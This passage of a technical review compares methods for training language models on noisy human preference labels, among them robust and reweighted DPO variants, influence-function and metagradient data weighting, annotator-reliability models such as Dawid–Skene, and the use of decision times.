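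### A language-model test with known flips

Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons. They flipped 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random and, at each rate, trained for two passes over the data with three random seeds. They gave robust and conservative DPO the true flip rate. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 compared each model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of ordinary DPO trained on the unflipped labels, so a 50% win rate means matching that baseline.

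| Labels flipped | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | – | – | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 43.9% | 49.4% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 36.6% | 46.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

Robust DPO recovers part of the win rate lost to flipped labels. Conservative DPO lowers the win rate further, as expected from the arithmetic above. When 10% of labels are flipped, its average update matches that of ordinary DPO with 18% flipped, and its win rate of 43.9% lies between ordinary DPO's win rates at 10% and 20%.

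PLC-DPO and RW-DPO stay level as the flip rate rises. At a 30% flip rate, the difference between them is well within the variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation of 2.9 points for RW-DPO. Luo and colleagues chose the cut using one of the nine runs with flipped labels, but the win rate on that run hardly changed between cuts of 0.85 and 1.25.

The researchers knew which labels they had flipped, so they could check which ones RW-DPO flagged. At a flip rate of 30%, it flagged 18% of the comparisons. Half of the flagged labels had been flipped (about 1,760) and half had not (about 1,790). About 4,200 other flipped labels kept their full weight. At a flip rate of 10%, only 24% of the flagged labels had been flipped. Both results are better than random flagging, which would be right 30% and 10% of the time, but far worse than those in the simulations with clear-cut flips.

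PLC-DPO applied more correction but was less accurate in targeting the flipped comparisons. It put about 11% of its total weight on reversed labels, and the flipped comparisons' share of that weight was no larger than their share of the dataset. Luo and colleagues computed this from the final policy, which had already trained on the flipped labels twice, so the corrections may have been more accurate earlier in training.

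The resistance to flips also depends on the second epoch. After one epoch, raising the rate of added flips from zero to 30% cut RW-DPO's win rate from 48.8% to 31.6%, PLC-DPO's from 48.5% to 32.6%, and ordinary DPO's from 37.8% to 26.4%. RW-DPO and PLC-DPO were still ahead, but they lost more points than ordinary DPO. Luo and colleagues explain that the weights come from the policy's own gaps, which are more informative after more training.

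### PLC-DPO's own tests

Cho and colleagues tested PLC-DPO more widely, on four preference datasets and models of up to 8 billion parameters. They reported 57 win rates, each for one method against ordinary DPO trained on the same data. PLC-DPO had the highest average win rate, 60.5%, and its lowest was 41.2%.

The results behind the average differ widely between datasets. PLC-DPO reached 60.7% on UltraFeedback, just ahead of ROPO's 59.6%, and 74.3% on HH-Golden, a version of HH-RLHF with better preferred responses. On Nectar and ORPO-mix, it scored 50.6% and 50.2%, no better than ordinary DPO. A baseline labelled "rDPO" came second overall with 55.5%, but it may not be robust DPO, because the experimental section cites a paper on response length for it.

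ROPO's fixed budget hurts its performance. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, its win rate against ordinary DPO trained on the same labels was 25.9% on the original Nectar labels and 69.3% after the researchers flipped 30% of them. PLC-DPO's win rates were 50.0% and 72.3%. Both methods' win rates rose partly because ordinary DPO gets worse when trained on the flipped labels.

A separate test compared PLC-DPO with ordinary DPO trained on unflipped labels, using Qwen2.5-1.5B as the policy and the 80 Vicuna questions as prompts. After one epoch, PLC-DPO scored between 61.9% and 71.3% at flip rates from 5% to 30%. This is hard to reconcile with the sharp one-epoch decline that Luo and colleagues found on 2,000 prompts with the same starting model. The Vicuna figures are very noisy, though. When Cho and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model using ordinary DPO with three seeds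 and compared each version with the first, the average win rate was 41.3%, even though the method was the same.

Their evidence on finding flipped labels is also mixed. They report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen flipped comparison gets a higher flip score than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUROC was 0.73 in one test with 20% of labels flipped. In another test, where they flipped labels on hard pairs, it was 0.49 with 20% flipped and 0.29 with 5% flipped, which is worse than guessing.

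### Why the methods also help without added flips

Both leading methods beat ordinary DPO on data without added label flips, by about 11 points after one epoch and 3 to 4 points after two. Correcting the added flips therefore can't explain all of their good results at high flip rates.

The flags support the same conclusion. At a flip rate of 30%, about 26% of the comparisons that RW-DPO left at full weight were still flips. Judging by its results at flip rates of 20% and 30%, ordinary DPO would score roughly 37% with that share of flips, while RW-DPO scored 55.1%. The estimate is rough, because the flips that RW-DPO gives less weight are the ones that push hardest against the policy. But even removing every flip would only bring ordinary DPO back to 50%, which is still below RW-DPO's score.

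Policies trained with PLC-DPO and RW-DPO predict clean labels worse than policies trained with ordinary DPO, which suggests that these methods don't work by repairing labels. With 30% of training labels flipped, the DPO reward gap matched the unflipped labels on 65.3% of held-out comparisons after ordinary DPO, 61.0% after PLC-DPO and 61.2% after RW-DPO. Conservative DPO had the highest accuracy, 66.9%, and the lowest win rate.

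One possible explanation is that UltraFeedback contains errors of its own. Cho and colleagues found that Skywork-Reward-V2 disagreed with 22.9% of the original labels in a held-out sample, and that PLC-DPO's flip score predicted those disagreements fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.78. But Skywork-Reward-V2 was also the judge in most of these experiments, so reversing the labels it disagrees with would raise the win rate whether or not the labels were wrong. With a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, PLC-DPO won 56.8% of 200 comparisons with ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and 61.3% of 80 on Vicuna, which supports a real gain over ordinary DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, its lead over ROPO was half a win.

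The methods may also work by filtering out difficult comparisons. RW-DPO gives less weight to comparisons with a high loss, the kind that Gao and colleagues dropped from UltraFeedback with large gains. If this filtering is what helps, it matters little that at least half of the labels flagged as wrong are correct. But RW-DPO could then also share the risks of dropping these comparisons, such as losing rare skills and favouring longer answers, and the win rates here are not corrected for length.

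PLC-DPO's results on HH-Golden are easier to explain this way than by flipped labels. PLC-DPO had its largest advantage over standard DPO on this dataset, even though few of the labels should be wrong, since each pair contains an improved response and an ordinary one.

PLC-DPO seems to benefit from reversing labels as well as weakening comparisons, even when few labels need reversing. On UltraFeedback without added flips, Cho and colleagues removed one component at a time from the version trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Across four sets of prompts, the full method averaged 59.0%. Without the flipped state, the average fell to 51.6%, and a version that only reduced the weight of uncertain comparisons reached 53.4%. Removing the tied state lowered the average by only 1.4 points. When the policy disagrees with a label, reversing the label trains the policy further towards what it already prefers, even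 if the label was right. This can strengthen good habits in a capable model, but it can also strengthen a bias that the policy picked up early. Delaying the corrections should reduce that risk. In a test with 20% flips, extending the ordinary DPO phase from 7% to 30% of training raised the average win rate from 71.0% to 73.6%.

Finally, the baseline may have needed more training. A second epoch raised ordinary DPO on clean labels from 37.8% to 50.0%. Luo and colleagues observe that weakening contradicted comparisons makes the remaining gaps grow faster, which moves the policy further from its starting point in the same number of steps. Training ordinary DPO for longer, or with a higher learning rate, would show how much of the advantage comes from moving further.

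## Weighting comparisons by their effect on the trained model

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO correct a label when the policy disagrees with it, so a bias that the policy picks up early can determine which labels count. Another group of methods uses comparisons from outside the training data that the developer trusts. These methods estimate whether giving a training comparison slightly more weight would improve the trained model's results on the trusted comparisons, and they raise or lower its weight accordingly.

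The trusted comparisons form the target set. Write ℓᵢ(θ) for the loss on training comparison i, where θ stands for the model's parameters. Training minimises the weighted loss

L_w(θ) = w₁ℓ₁(θ) + w₂ℓ₂(θ) + … + wₙℓₙ(θ), with every wᵢ ≥ 0.

Ordinary training sets every weight to 1. Let θ(w) be the parameters that training reaches with weights w, and let T(θ) be the average loss on the target set. The developer's problem is to

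choose w to minimise T(θ(w)).

This problem has two levels. The inner level trains the model with a given set of weights, and the outer level adjusts the weights. Trial and error would take a full training run for every guess, and a large dataset has more than 100,000 weights. Practical methods instead compute or estimate how T would change with each weight and adjust all the weights together.

### One update by hand

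Suppose a reward model has two parameters, one for correctness and one for length, and both start at zero. In comparison A, the annotator chose a response that is one unit more correct than the alternative and equally long. In comparison B, the annotator chose a response that is one unit longer than the alternative and equally correct. The target set contains one comparison, in which an expert chose a response that is one unit more correct and one unit shorter than the alternative.

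1. Take one training step with both weights at 1 and a learning rate of 1. Each label pushes its own parameter up by 0.5, so the parameters become (0.5, 0.5).
2. On the target comparison, the credit for correctness and the penalty for brevity now cancel. The margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69.
3. The gradient of the target loss is (−0.5, 0.5). The gradients of A and B were (−0.5, 0) and (0, −0.5). Multiplying each of them with the target gradient, entry by entry, and adding up gives 0.25 for A and −0.25 for B. A positive product means that a step on that comparison also lowers the target loss.
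4. The derivative of the target loss with respect to a weight is this product times minus the learning rate, so it is −0.25 for A and 0.25 for B. Moving the weights one unit against their derivatives raises A's weight to 1.25 and lowers B's to 0.75.
5. Repeat the training step from the start with the new weights. The parameters become (0.625, 0.375), the margin on the target comparison is 0.25, and the loss drops to 0.58.

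After six updates like this, B's weight reaches zero. B's label may still reflect the annotator's real preference, since many people like longer answers. If the expert had preferred the longer response, B's weight would have increased. The weights measure how useful a label is for one target, so two developers with different targets can get different weights from the same dataset.

### Influence scores

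A single step is a poor guide to the finished model, because later comparisons can repeat or undo its effect. Influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, estimate the effect at the end of training:

influence of comparison i = −∇T(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ).

Here ∇ is the gradient and H is the Hessian matrix, which describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. A positive influence means extra weight on the comparison would raise the target loss. If the other labels already determine a parameter firmly, the loss curves sharply in that direction and H⁻¹ shrinks the estimated effect. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, H is the matrix M from D-optimal design, up to a constant.

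The Hessian of a language model is too large to compute, so every practical method approximates it or leaves it out. TracIn leaves it out and adds up the products from step 3 over several saved versions of the model, each multiplied by the learning rate. TRAK compresses every gradient with a random projection and builds a small substitute for the Hessian from the compressed gradients.

Developers usually use these scores to filter out the most harmful comparisons. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, tested this on about 8,500 human comparisons of short summaries, using 100 held-out comparisons as the target set. Removing the most harmful 10% raised a reward model's accuracy by 1.5%, which is within the margin of error for the 1,000 test comparisons. Without the Hessian, the scores were about as good as random selection at finding harmful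 comparisons, though better at finding helpful ones. The test was hard because the researchers left out the original posts to reduce computation, so the reward model had to judge the summaries alone, and because the target labels came from the same crowd workers as the training labels.

Influence functions are more useful when the target set isolates a known bias. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) flipped 6.56% of the labels in a sample of 15,000 HH-RLHF comparisons to favour longer responses. Their target set contained 2,629 comparisons in which the better response was short. In a similar test for flattery, they flipped 4.17% of the labels and used only 171 target comparisons. In both tests, influence scores detected the flipped labels better than GPT-4o and several outlier-detection methods. The researchers also applied the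 scores to the original dataset, where people judged 47 of 100 flagged comparisons to be mislabelled, so deleting all 100 would have removed more acceptable labels than wrong ones.

### Learning weights during training

Driss, Frick and colleagues (October 2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, compute the effect of each comparison's weight by differentiating through the training steps instead of estimating it from the finished model. This derivative is called the metagradient. Four of the paper's seven authors list an affiliation with Arena, which released the training data, and the other three with Hiddenweights.

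The method works like this:

1. Set every weight to 1 and divide the training run into segments, usually ten.
2. Train the model on one segment with the current weights.
3. Measure the loss on the target set and work backwards through every training step in the segment to find how that loss depends on each weight.
4. Raise the weights that would lower the target loss and reduce the others, stopping at zero.
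5. Move on to the next segment. At the end of the run, return the model to its starting point, keep the weights and go through the data again.

In the main experiments, step 4 changes a weight by 0.1 regardless of the size of the metagradient. Each comparison appears in only one segment per run, so over ten runs its weight can fall to 0 or rise to about 2, but the method never reverses its label.

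Longer segments capture more of a comparison's later effects but allow less frequent updates. Driss and colleagues found that very short segments significantly harmed the results. The shortest segment is a single training step, as in the example with A and B, and several earlier weighting methods work that way. Methods can also differ in their starting weights. *DORM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from reliability weights based on model uncertainty and disagreement, then refines them on validation data.

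### Results on Arena votes

The main experiment trained a reward model based on Qwen2.5-0.5B on 155,577 votes from Arena users, with ties and longer conversations removed. The target set, STEM, contained 6,796 comparisons in mathematics, science and coding, and the test set contained another 6,796. Their labels came from annotators with relevant degrees or software experience, and from mathematical solutions known to be right or wrong.

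Weighting reduced the test loss to 0.578, compared with 0.619 for the best selection method, TRAK, which dropped a tenth of the votes. Driss and colleagues report a 15% improvement over unweighted training, which implies a loss of about 0.68 without weights. That is barely better than the 0.693 a model would score by giving every response a 50% chance. A loss of 0.578 corresponds to a typical probability of 56% for the response that the label favours, compared with 54% for TRAK. On three smaller training sets, the loss with weighting was 0.025 to 0.033 lower than with the best selection method.

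In a separate experiment with the same votes and the same target, weighting reduced the test loss from 0.6631 to 0.5572. The first experiment compared weighting with selection methods, while this one tracked a reward model over successive training runs without comparing other methods. The unweighted loss was about 0.68 in the first experiment and 0.66 in this one, and the paper doesn't explain which settings changed. Weighting reduced the loss by similar proportions, 15% and 16%, but the 0.5572 can't fairly be compared with TRAK's 0.619 from the first experiment.

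A reward model can have a lower loss without picking the better response more often. Arena users and STEM annotators disagree about many things, so a model trained on Arena votes may be overconfident on STEM comparisons, and weights that only shrink its margins would then reduce the loss. Driss and colleagues don't report accuracy on these comparisons and didn't train a policy with any of the reward models.

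In another experiment, the researchers did measure ranking, by averaging the rewards for each language model's responses and checking whether the averages put the models in the same order as human votes. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Ordinary training gave 0.541, weights chosen to reduce the usual loss on the target set gave 0.565, and weights chosen to improve the ranking gave 0.625. Training the reward model directly on the ranking objective gave only 0.325, so the objective worked much better for choosing weights than for training. Over nine tests, each with a different group of language models held out, the median correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.95. Averages over many responses hide errors on individual comparisons, but the improvement can't come from smaller margins alone.

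### Keeping only the top tenth

Selection did badly when it kept only a small share of the votes. Driss and colleagues tested each method with different shares, repeating the kept votes so that every run had the same number of training steps.

| Method | Test loss, 90% kept | Test loss, 10% kept | Share of the kept 10% favouring the shorter response |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.619 | 1.023 | 45.3% |
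| Influence functions | 0.627 | 1.764 | 57.2% |
| TracIn | 0.643 | 1.739 | 80.6% |

The losses at 10% are far worse than guessing, which means that the reward models were confidently wrong. Response length may be one cause. The paper's main text reports that aggressive selection drifts towards longer responses, but the detailed audit in its appendix shows the reverse. In the full dataset, 40.3% of votes favour the shorter response. All three methods raised that share, and TracIn doubled it. A reward model trained on the 10% of data that TracIn selected could learn to favour short answers and then give very low probabilities to experts' choices of longer ones.

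Length can't be the whole explanation, because influence functions had a slightly higher loss than TracIn despite a much smaller drift. Repetition may add to the problem, since the model trains on each vote in the kept tenth ten times. Another reason is that each score describes the effect of a small change in one weight, while removing 90% of the data is a large change. The comparisons that remain may all push the model in the same direction. The metagradient method avoids this by changing weights a little at a time and remeasuring the target loss after each change.

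### Bots and Gemini labels

Arena's votes include spam. To test whether weighting could deal with it, the researchers mixed 10,000 comparisons that Arena had flagged as bot or adversarial activity with between 10,000 and 100,000 ordinary votes. The target was Expert, a set of 3,000 Arena votes on sophisticated, specialised prompts. Adding the flagged comparisons could make the reward model worse, especially when there were few ordinary votes. Weighting reversed the damage in almost every mixture, and the weights of the flagged comparisons gradually fell, although the algorithm had no information about which ones were flagged.

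The same approach can get more from a limited supply of human labels. Driss and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash judge the pairs that Arena users had voted on. It agreed with the users 68% of the time, nearly as often as experts agree with each other on long research reports. The researchers then trained reward models on 45,000 human labels, on 110,000 Gemini labels for other pairs, and on both together, again with Expert as the target.

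Without weights, the human labels alone gave the lowest test loss. The Gemini labels alone did poorly, and adding them to the human labels made the result worse. With weights, the gap in test loss between the Gemini and human labels was much smaller, and the mixture did best. Weighting therefore got more from the 45,000 human judgments without anyone labelling more training comparisons.

This is the most useful result for a developer who can't collect more labels, but the evidence for it is weak. The test set has only 547 comparisons. The 3,000 human votes in the target set also guided the algorithm, but the unweighted models were trained without them. A fair baseline would add those votes to the unweighted training data.

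### A weighting rule for new data and larger models

A separate weight for each comparison is useless for a comparison that arrives later. The researchers therefore also learned a rule that computes the weight from the text:

w = log(1 + e^(a·φ + b)).

Here φ is a list of 4,608 numbers that a fixed OpenAI embedding model produces from the prompt and the two responses, 1,536 for each text. The formula keeps every weight positive. The algorithm learns the 4,608 coefficients in a and the constant b, so step 4 uses the metagradients to update these 4,609 numbers instead of the individual weights.

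On sets of about 45,000 human comparisons, the rule did about as well as individual weights while learning a tenth as many numbers. Inside the exponent, it adds separate contributions from the prompt and from each response, so it can learn to favour a topic or a style, but its weights can't depend on whether a response answers its prompt correctly. Its performance suggests that much of the benefit on STEM comes from finding relevant comparisons rather than spotting individual mistakes.

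Because metagradients take a lot of compute, Driss and colleagues learned the weights with a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model and reused them to train models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The training data combined 45,000 human votes with 5,000 STEM comparisons. Both the individual weights and the rule lowered the test loss at every size. The rule also helped when the researchers applied it to the full set of 155,577 votes, most of which had not been used to learn it. In the ranking experiment, a rule learned on 50,000 comparisons and applied to 92,000 raised the correlation on held-out data from 0.648 to 0.915, close to the 0.925 from individual weights.

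That reuse matters because the search for weights takes several training runs. With about 77,000 votes, weighting took 58 GPU-hours to offer a better trade-off between compute and test loss than the other methods, at a loss of 0.635. With 30,000 votes and 10,000 flagged comparisons, it took 49 GPU-hours to reach a loss of 0.637. When less compute is available, selection is the better choice. The comparison somewhat favors selection, because the researchers didn't count the compute used to produce its saved models or search for the best share to keep.

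### Doing without a target set

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, replace the target set with a test of consistency. A policy should favour the same response if someone rewords the prompt without changing its meaning. Their method translates prompts into Chinese and back into English, leaves the responses alone, and repeats these steps during DPO training:

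1. Take a trial step with the current weights.
2. Note which response the resulting policy favours under the original prompt, and skip the comparison if the policy is less than 60% sure.
3. Measure how strongly the policy favours that response under the reworded prompt.
4. Adjust the weights so that a trial step would make it favour the response more strongly, then take the real step.

A small network computes the weights from the DPO reward gap and the sum of the two responses' implicit rewards. The method adjusts the network using the same products of gradients as in the example with A and B, but estimates them by moving the policy slightly forwards and backwards and comparing the losses.

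The weakness is that a policy can be consistently wrong. If it always favours the longer response, rewording the prompt will rarely change its choice. Qu and colleagues checked this with policies trained on unaltered labels. When these policies were at least 60% sure about a comparison, they favoured the same response under both wordings 94% of the time for TL;DR, a set of summary comparisons, and 97% of the time for HH-RLHF. But their choices matched the human label only 83% of the time for TL;DR and 76% for HH-RLHF.

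The researchers flipped known shares of the labels, so they could check where the weights ended up. The last column follows from their averages.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | Average weight, unflipped | Average weight, flipped | Flipped labels' share of all weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 10% |
| TL;DR | 30% | 0.69 | 0.39 | 20% |
| TL;DR | 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 33% |
| HH-RLHF | 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 | 15% |
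| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 24% |
| HH-RLHF | 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 39% |

When 20% of the labels in TL;DR are flipped, the weights halve the influence of the flipped labels. On HH-RLHF with 40% flipped, the weights have almost no effect, so the method fails when labels are very noisy, which is when a developer most needs it. The policy also learns from the flipped labels, and with so many of them, its reward gaps no longer distinguish correct labels from flipped ones.

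GPT-5.1 compared the resulting policies with policies trained by ordinary DPO on the same flipped labels. Meta-reweighted DPO won 61% to 74% of comparisons in five of the six settings. In the sixth, HH-RLHF with 40% of labels flipped, it won 41%, lost 17% and tied the rest. Robust DPO did about as well there, with 41% wins and 19% losses.

The method's average win rate was 61% with the consistency test and 58% with a target set instead. This doesn't show that trusted labels are unnecessary, because the target sets contained only 256 or 512 comparisons and nobody had checked them by hand. The researchers reversed a label only if three language models all classified it as wrong. The difference is also small compared with the effect of changing the method's settings. On TL;DR with 20% of labels flipped, the win rate was 62% with a threshold of 60%, but 55% with a threshold of 55% and 51% with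 a threshold of 70%. Each result comes from a single training run.

Closeness to the current policy can also substitute for a target set. Two methods from 2024 use it to handle outdated labels. Weighted Preference Optimization, a variant of DPO, gives more weight to comparisons whose responses the current policy is likely to write. Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, filter comparisons instead of weighting them. They pause training, have the policy answer the dataset's prompts, and retrain the reward model on the 2,000 comparisons whose responses are most similar in style to the policy's answers. They define the "inverse alignment problem" as finding the best reward model for a fixed policy and a fixed set of comparisons.

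The experiments tested four versions of the filter on GPT-2 Medium, a small model even then. After two rounds, the policies won 53% to 59% of the time against a policy whose reward model had learned from 2,000 random comparisons, and 41% to 55% of the time against one whose reward model had learned from 75,000. Only 51% to 71% of the selected prompts stayed the same from one round to the next, so the selection did follow the policy. Closeness doesn't depend on whether a label is right, so these methods give a flipped label more influence if it involves a typical response.

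### When a target set counts as free

A target set takes no extra human effort if its labels already exist for another reason. The Expert set qualifies because Arena filtered it from votes it had already collected. Public datasets like HelpSteer3-Preference also qualify if their annotators' preferences match what the developer wants. Some fields barely need human labels, because answers such as sums are easy to check and tests can check programs. *DaJ* (2026) applies two-level weighting to a model that chooses between solutions to coding problems, and trains it with rewards that a computer can verify.

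For a subject such as legal advice, a developer may have to pay experts for labels, and could use all of those labels for training instead of putting some in the target set. Driss and colleagues compared these two options, starting from 33,000 human votes with up to 6,796 STEM comparisons to use. At every budget they tried, putting 250 of the STEM comparisons in the target set and training on the rest gave a lower test loss than training on all of them. Trusted labels can be worth buying if 250 of them improve the use of 33,000 others, but the method then isn't implicit in the strict sense.

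They also offer a mathematical explanation for why so few labels can help so much. In a simplified regression problem, half of the training labels contain a small systematic error linked to an irrelevant feature. Training on all the data and then fine-tuning on a few clean examples never fully removes the error, because there are too few examples to correct every parameter. Using the same examples to choose which subset of the data to train on removes the error as the dataset grows, because they are needed only to distinguish better subsets from worse ones. The proof assumes a search through every subset of a given size, which no practical algorithm can do.

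Weights can overfit a small target set. With 155,577 individual weights and 3,000 Expert votes, the first few updates lowered the test loss, but later ones lowered only the target loss. The researchers used another 100 trusted comparisons to decide when to stop. A developer also needs a separate test set, because data used to set the weights would give a biased estimate of the result. All of these labels count toward the human effort required.

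Weights chosen for a narrow target, such as mathematics and coding, may also suppress comparisons that teach tact or good storytelling, much as difficulty filters removed mathematical ones. Driss and colleagues tested their STEM-weighted reward models only on STEM comparisons. A developer who wants a general assistant needs a target set that covers everything the assistant should do well, which is harder to find ready-made.

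## Using who gave the label, and how fast or how firmly

Some evidence about a label's quality is already stored with it. Labelling software can record who gave the label and how long they took, and many projects also ask how much better the chosen response is. This information can help distinguish flips from honest minority choices, which the policy's disagreement with a single label can't do.

Suppose half the labels come from careful annotators, who flip 5% of theirs, and half from careless annotators, who flip 35%, so that 20% of all labels are flipped. At a true margin of 2, 65% of the labels that favour the worse response are flips, but the share is 28% among the careful annotators' labels and 80% among the careless annotators'. A developer who knows the annotators' error rates can leave the careful annotators' labels unchanged and distrust those from the careless annotators.

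### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Suppose three annotators compare responses A and B. Two of them, who are right 60% of the time, choose A. The third, who is right 90% of the time, chooses B. A majority vote picks A, but the probabilities favour B:

- If A is better, the chance of these three votes is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036.
- If B is better, it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144.

If A and B were equally likely to be better before the votes and the annotators make errors independently, B is now four times as likely as A to be better, a probability of 80%. This calculation gives each vote a weight of log(q/(1 − q)), where q is the annotator's accuracy. The weight is 0.41 at 60% accuracy and 2.20 at 90%, so it takes six annotators with 60% accuracy to outvote one with 90%.

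Developers rarely know q in advance. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a procedure that estimates the accuracies and the true labels together:

1. Guess the true label of each comparison, for instance by majority vote.
2. Measure how often each annotator's labels differ from the guesses.
3. Use these error rates to recompute the probability of each possible true label, as in the example.
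4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle, counting each possible true label in proportion to its probability.

Step 2 produces a confusion matrix for each annotator, which lists how often they give each answer for each true label. This can distinguish an annotator who picks the wrong response from one who calls too many comparisons ties.

The procedure works because agreement between annotators depends on their accuracy. If their errors are independent and equally likely whichever response is better, the rate a₁₂ at which annotators 1 and 2 agree satisfies

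2a₁₂ − 1 = (2q₁ − 1)(2q₂ − 1).

In the example, the two weaker annotators would agree with each other 52% of the time, and each would agree with the stronger one 58% of the time. Those three pairwise rates are enough to recover accuracies of 60%, 60% and 90%, provided most annotators do better than chance. Two annotators aren't enough, because an agreement rate of 52% would also fit accuracies of 90% and 52.5%.

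The method needs at least three annotators, and every two of them must have labeled some of the same comparisons. The less accurate the annotators are, the more shared comparisons it takes to estimate their accuracy. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and all label the same 100 comparisons, the standard error of each estimated accuracy is about six percentage points. If they are each right only 60% of the time, reaching that precision takes more than 1,000 shared comparisons.

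Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues introduced in 2013, applies the same idea to comparisons. It gives each response a score and each annotator a reliability η, and models the probability that the annotator prefers the first response as

ησ(m) + (1 − η)σ(−m),

where m is the difference between the two scores. This is Copas's formula again, with a separate flip rate for each annotator where RW-DPO has one for each comparison.

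The shared scores reduce the need for annotators to judge the same pairs. If many people prefer A to B and B to C, an annotator who prefers C to A looks less reliable, even if nobody else compared those two. In RLHF, a reward model could supply the scores, so that annotators who judged different pairs can still be compared. But the reward model learns from the same labels, so if most annotators trust confident wording too much, it will score such wording too highly, and the few annotators who check the facts will look unreliable.

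### A test with two multi-annotator datasets

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the Dawid–Skene approach to language models. Their method, RGPO, estimates a confusion matrix for each annotator and, for each comparison, the probabilities that A is better, B is better, or the two are tied. It drops comparisons where a tie is most likely and trains on the rest with the estimated labels, giving more weight to those on which reliable annotators agree.

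The experiments used 11,824 comparisons from HelpSteer2 and the MultiPref dataset, in which 227 annotators gave 41,844 labels, or about 184 each. The baselines counted every annotator's vote equally. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for DPO and for SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model.

| Model and dataset | Before training | DPO | DPO with RGPO | SimPO | SimPO with RGPO |
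|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MultiPref | 30.3% | 35.6% | 38.3% | 60.5% | 63.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, HelpSteer2 | 30.3% | 28.8% | 31.8% | 28.6% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiPref | 49.1% | 50.8% | 52.0% | 73.1% | 80.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HelpSteer2 | 49.1% | 44.3% | 46.4% | 31.0% | 38.5% |

RGPO raised the win rate in every row. Across algorithms and benchmarks, it did better in 32 of 36 comparisons, and Huang and colleagues mark 15 of those improvements as statistically significant. They report only one random seed, so the tests don't cover variation between training runs. On HelpSteer2, both Qwen models still did worse after training with RGPO than before training.

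Much of the gain may come from filtering. RGPO classified 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% for the equal vote, so it trained on about a fifth fewer comparisons. The smaller dataset also accounts for the fall of about 19% in training time per epoch, which the paper presents as an efficiency gain. With DPO on Llama, the estimated labels alone gave a win rate of 37.5%, and the consistency weights alone gave 35.8%, barely above plain DPO.

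As a control, the researchers removed labels that annotators had marked as unsure or as random guesses. This reached 36.1% but removed only 4% of the labels. A fairer control would remove as many comparisons as RGPO does, choosing those with the most evenly split votes. Without that test, it's unclear how much RGPO gains from knowing who gave each label.

The consistency weights are also milder than they sound. With the default settings, the published formula gives a unanimous comparison a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split one 0.50, so the split comparison still has more than half the influence of the unanimous one.

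Huang and colleagues don't state a minimum overlap. MultiPref has four labels per comparison, but the reliability scores were unstable for annotators who had labelled only a few comparisons. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so they used each annotation's position in the list as a stand-in for the annotator's identity. They found that the positions differed systematically, but if several people share a position, its score doesn't measure any one person's reliability.

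The reliability score needs careful interpretation because it averages accuracy over three cases: A is better, B is better, or they tie. Someone who always picks the better response but never declares a tie scores only 0.67, close to the MultiPref average of 0.65.

RGPO is an implicit method only if several people have already labelled each comparison.

### What decision time adds

People usually choose faster when they have a strong preference. The drift-diffusion model from psychology describes this with a running total of evidence. The total starts at zero and drifts towards the preferred response at a speed v, which represents the strength of the preference, while random noise pushes it up and down. The person chooses when the total reaches a barrier, at +a for one response and −a for the other. A more cautious person has a larger a, and so takes longer but chooses more consistently.

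Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use these formulas:

- The chance of choosing the preferred response is 1/(1 + e^(−2av)).
- If choices count as +1 and −1, the mean choice is tanh(av), where tanh is a curve that rises from −1 to 1.
- The mean decision time is (a/v) · tanh(av), or a² if v is zero.

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a margin of 2av. Dividing the mean choice by the mean decision time cancels the tanh and leaves v/a, the strength of the preference relative to the person's caution.

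With a = 1, a strength of 1 gives a choice rate of about 88% and a mean decision time of 0.76 in the model's units. A strength of 3 gives about 99.8% and 0.33, and a strength of 4 gives 99.97% and 0.25. Between strengths of 3 and 4, the choice rate barely changes, but the mean time falls by about a quarter. To separate these two strengths by two standard errors, a developer would need about 2,500 choices on each pair, or about 30 if decision times were also recorded.

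The last column of the next table compares how much information timed and untimed choices give about preference strength. It follows from the two estimators' error formulas and assumes that people behave exactly as the model predicts.

| Strength v, with a = 1 | Bradley–Terry margin | Chooses the preferred response | Mean decision time | Worth of a timed choice in untimed choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
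| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 6 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 34 |

Timing helps most when the preferred response is obvious, and it adds nothing when the two responses are tied. Preference data for language models contain many near ties, so the average benefit would be far below the 34-fold figure. When timing does help, it mostly improves the estimate of how strongly one response is preferred, rather than the ranking.

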